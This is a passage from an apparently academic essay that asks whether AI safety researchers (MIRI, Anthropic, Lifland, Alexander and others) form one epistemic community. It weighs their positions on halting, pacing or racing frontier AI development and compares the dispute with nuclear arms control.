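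Researchers who want a halt were not satisfied. Häggström (2026) had compared developers to people driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* he repeated that they should stop the car. He supposes that, once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, the most dangerous capabilities might be six generations of models away. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

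The proposed law could therefore provide roughly the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a great difference. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. That is more than the American lead over China allows without an international agreement. The dispute over days is thus largely about how long alignment will take.

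Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate with China, perhaps for an agreement like MIRI's. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down too. Amodei also wants to slow down, restrict China's access to chips and seek coordination. They disagree mainly about the order, since Lifland would stop before knowing whether China would agree and Amodei would not.

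Advocates of a halt disagree about this too. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander criticised people who tell companies and countries to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever their rivals do. He supports work towards a global pause but thinks it will probably fail, and he wants careful people still to be working inside the companies if it does. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He adds that his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they may first appear.

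Other critics doubted whether Amodei's proposals would work or whether Anthropic meant them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who think regulating one model at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Companies could then continue with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has not yet shown by its actions that it supports strong legislation.

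Even so, the gap narrowed. In February Anthropic said it could not commit to following its strictest recommendations alone. By December it had accepted a small unilateral delay and asked for a law to impose longer ones. Lifland called the second essay a step in the right direction. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers should train the next, more capable model at all while alignment is unsolved, and MIRI and Anthropic are furthest apart on this decision.

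### The verdict under each reading

On the practice reading, AI safety researchers have a common enterprise. They test models for dangerous capabilities, study alignment and advise governments, and they agreed on a research agenda in the Singapore Consensus. However, MIRI's treaty would prohibit much of Anthropic's daily work. The researchers still share an enterprise on this reading, but it is odd to say so when some of them want to make the others' work illegal.

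The three programmes also pass the test under the goal reading. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, Hendrycks's centre organised it, and MIRI's team cites it as evidence of agreement. Advocates of a national lead also want to prevent authoritarian dominance, and some might accept a higher risk from AI to do so. That would be a reason to doubt how firmly they hold the common goal, though nobody in the debate rejects it.

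On the direction reading, the three programmes do not qualify as an epistemic community. MIRI wants to stop development, Anthropic wants to continue more slowly, and Aschenbrenner wanted to hurry to gain time later. A common direction could be described broadly enough to include most of them, such as slowing the most advanced AI until safety work catches up. Amodei and Lifland would both accept that, and MIRI could regard a halt as its extreme case. But this wording would have excluded Anthropic's policy in February, and it obscures the choice governments face. The overlap is better evidence that a direction may be forming, as one did among ozone scientists in 1986, than that one already exists.

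The instrument reading gives a less clear result. The field does not agree on the treaty or on company scaling policies, the measures at the centre of the two programmes, but it largely agrees on some others. Nearly all the experts surveyed in 2023 supported outside audits, and both sides of the current debate want to control exports of AI chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate but supports the three chip bills that Amodei backs.

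This agreement does not amount to a common policy enterprise, because Anthropic wants export controls to preserve a lead, while MIRI's team wants them to stop countries outside the treaty from building superintelligence. They resemble the physicians and the animal welfare campaigner in the antibiotic example. If one shared measure were enough, the field would pass the instrument reading after failing the direction reading, and the stricter test would be easier to pass. A sensible instrument reading therefore has to require agreement on the main measure, which the field lacks.

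It also fails on the setting reading, because nobody has agreed on a limit for training runs, a waiting period or the capabilities that should trigger a halt. Anthropic recommends a different waiting period from the one it uses.

### One community, several or none yet

The best argument for one community with factions is that the three programmes share much the same account of the danger. Scher and colleagues and Anthropic both believe that developers cannot yet guarantee the behaviour of very capable systems, and both describe competition between developers as a collective action problem, in which each has a reason to continue even if all would be better off stopping. The two researchers in the example above also use the same reasoning, but with different numbers. By Haas's test of whether experts' models agree, they belong to one community. Whale biologists also shared a theory while disagreeing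 about how many whales were alive.

But the risk estimates in the AI dispute differ widely. A researcher who thinks a careful company would run a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and one who puts it at 5 per cent have very different causal beliefs about what Anthropic's policy would do. If those beliefs count, there are at least two communities, as there were in the South African dispute over AIDS.

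People do not divide neatly into several communities. Anthropic belongs to two of the three programmes. Lifland supports a treaty but also has a plan for a race. Alexander and Mowshowitz both want a global pause but disagree about whether careful people should work at the companies. By contrast, the South African doctors who prescribed drugs for HIV had no second plan based on the theory that the virus was harmless.

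Another possibility is that AI safety has not yet become an epistemic community. Its members have a goal, a shared fear and several candidate policies, as the bank supervisors did in the early 1980s, before they had a policy project. They also lack agreed ways to settle the questions that divide them. Scher and colleagues say that nobody has reliable methods for predicting when a model will become dangerous, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. The International AI Safety Report shows that experts can agree on how to describe the evidence, but this has not settled how hard alignment is.

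The last of these outcomes fits best if a community needs a policy direction, and one community with factions fits best if it needs only a goal. Several communities is the weakest description on either reading, although it could become accurate if the two sides stopped taking each other's evidence seriously. The same facts support the other two descriptions, so the choice between them depends on how strict the fourth criterion is.

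### The parallel with the arms controllers

People on all sides of the AI debate draw comparisons with nuclear arms control. Hendrycks and his colleagues took their main idea from mutual assured destruction. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one drafter of the proposed treaty compares closing a data centre under inspection to destroying missiles under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

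In the comparison with arms control, advocates of a halt resemble the disarmers, advocates of a national lead resemble the strategists who wanted superiority, and people who want to pace development resemble the arms controllers. Adler treated advocates of superiority as a rival community, so on his approach the whole AI safety field should not count as one community. The candidates for membership would be the people who favour pacing and those advocates of a halt who accept pacing as a step towards it.

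Some of them do accept interim measures, as some disarmers accepted arms control. MIRI's team proposes stages that begin with transparency, and Lifland welcomed part of Amodei's plan. But Westover and Sheffield object that the interim measures would make dangerous development look safe. A disarmer who believed an arms limit made war more likely would not have joined the arms controllers either.

The parallel with the arms controllers is weakest on timing. They had already agreed on a direction when they began advising President Kennedy. AI safety researchers have gained similar influence but still disagree about the direction. Governments have adopted the researchers' proposals for testing models, and company leaders have taken their warnings to the UN Security Council.

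There is also a strong argument that the AI dispute is deeper than theirs. In 1961 both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and every faction had to start from that fact. The factions could disagree about how many missiles were enough, and a government could settle on a number. If MIRI is right, there is no such number for superintelligence, because the first one built may kill everyone. A rival's fear of retaliation would not help, since the danger would come from the system itself. Some members of the field are also building the thing that others want to prevent. Those who think safety researchers should resign from AI companies believe their colleagues are doing something wrong, so their dispute is over principled beliefs rather than the best means.

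The best reply is that almost nobody in the expert debate thinks superintelligence should never exist. The title of MIRI's agreement refers to its "premature" creation, and the team describes conditions for lifting the ban. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland would resume development if China would not make a deal. The bill for a permanent ban comes from two politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. So all the experts quoted here think the decision to build should depend on evidence about risk, but they disagree about what the evidence shows.

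Physicists also disagreed about whether to build a weapon at all. In 1949 the scientists who advised the American Atomic Energy Commission recommended against an urgent programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, some of them on moral grounds. President Truman went ahead, and within a few years physicists who had been on opposite sides were discussing the same arms limits. So the dispute did not prevent experts from later sharing an approach to controlling the weapon. An advocate of a halt can answer that the physicists had time to do so only because a hydrogen bomb does nothing unless somebody uses it.

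The reply shows that the two sides may share their values, which makes the AI dispute less deep than it first appears, but it does not show that they share a direction. Someone who would build next year and someone who would build in 30 years can both say they will build when it is safe. Their dispute would be about timing only if they agreed on what would show that it is safe. MIRI's team suggests a record of success over several years but leaves the details open to debate. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that its own staff would write and outside reviewers would check. A researcher could accept either standard and still not know whether a particular model meets it.
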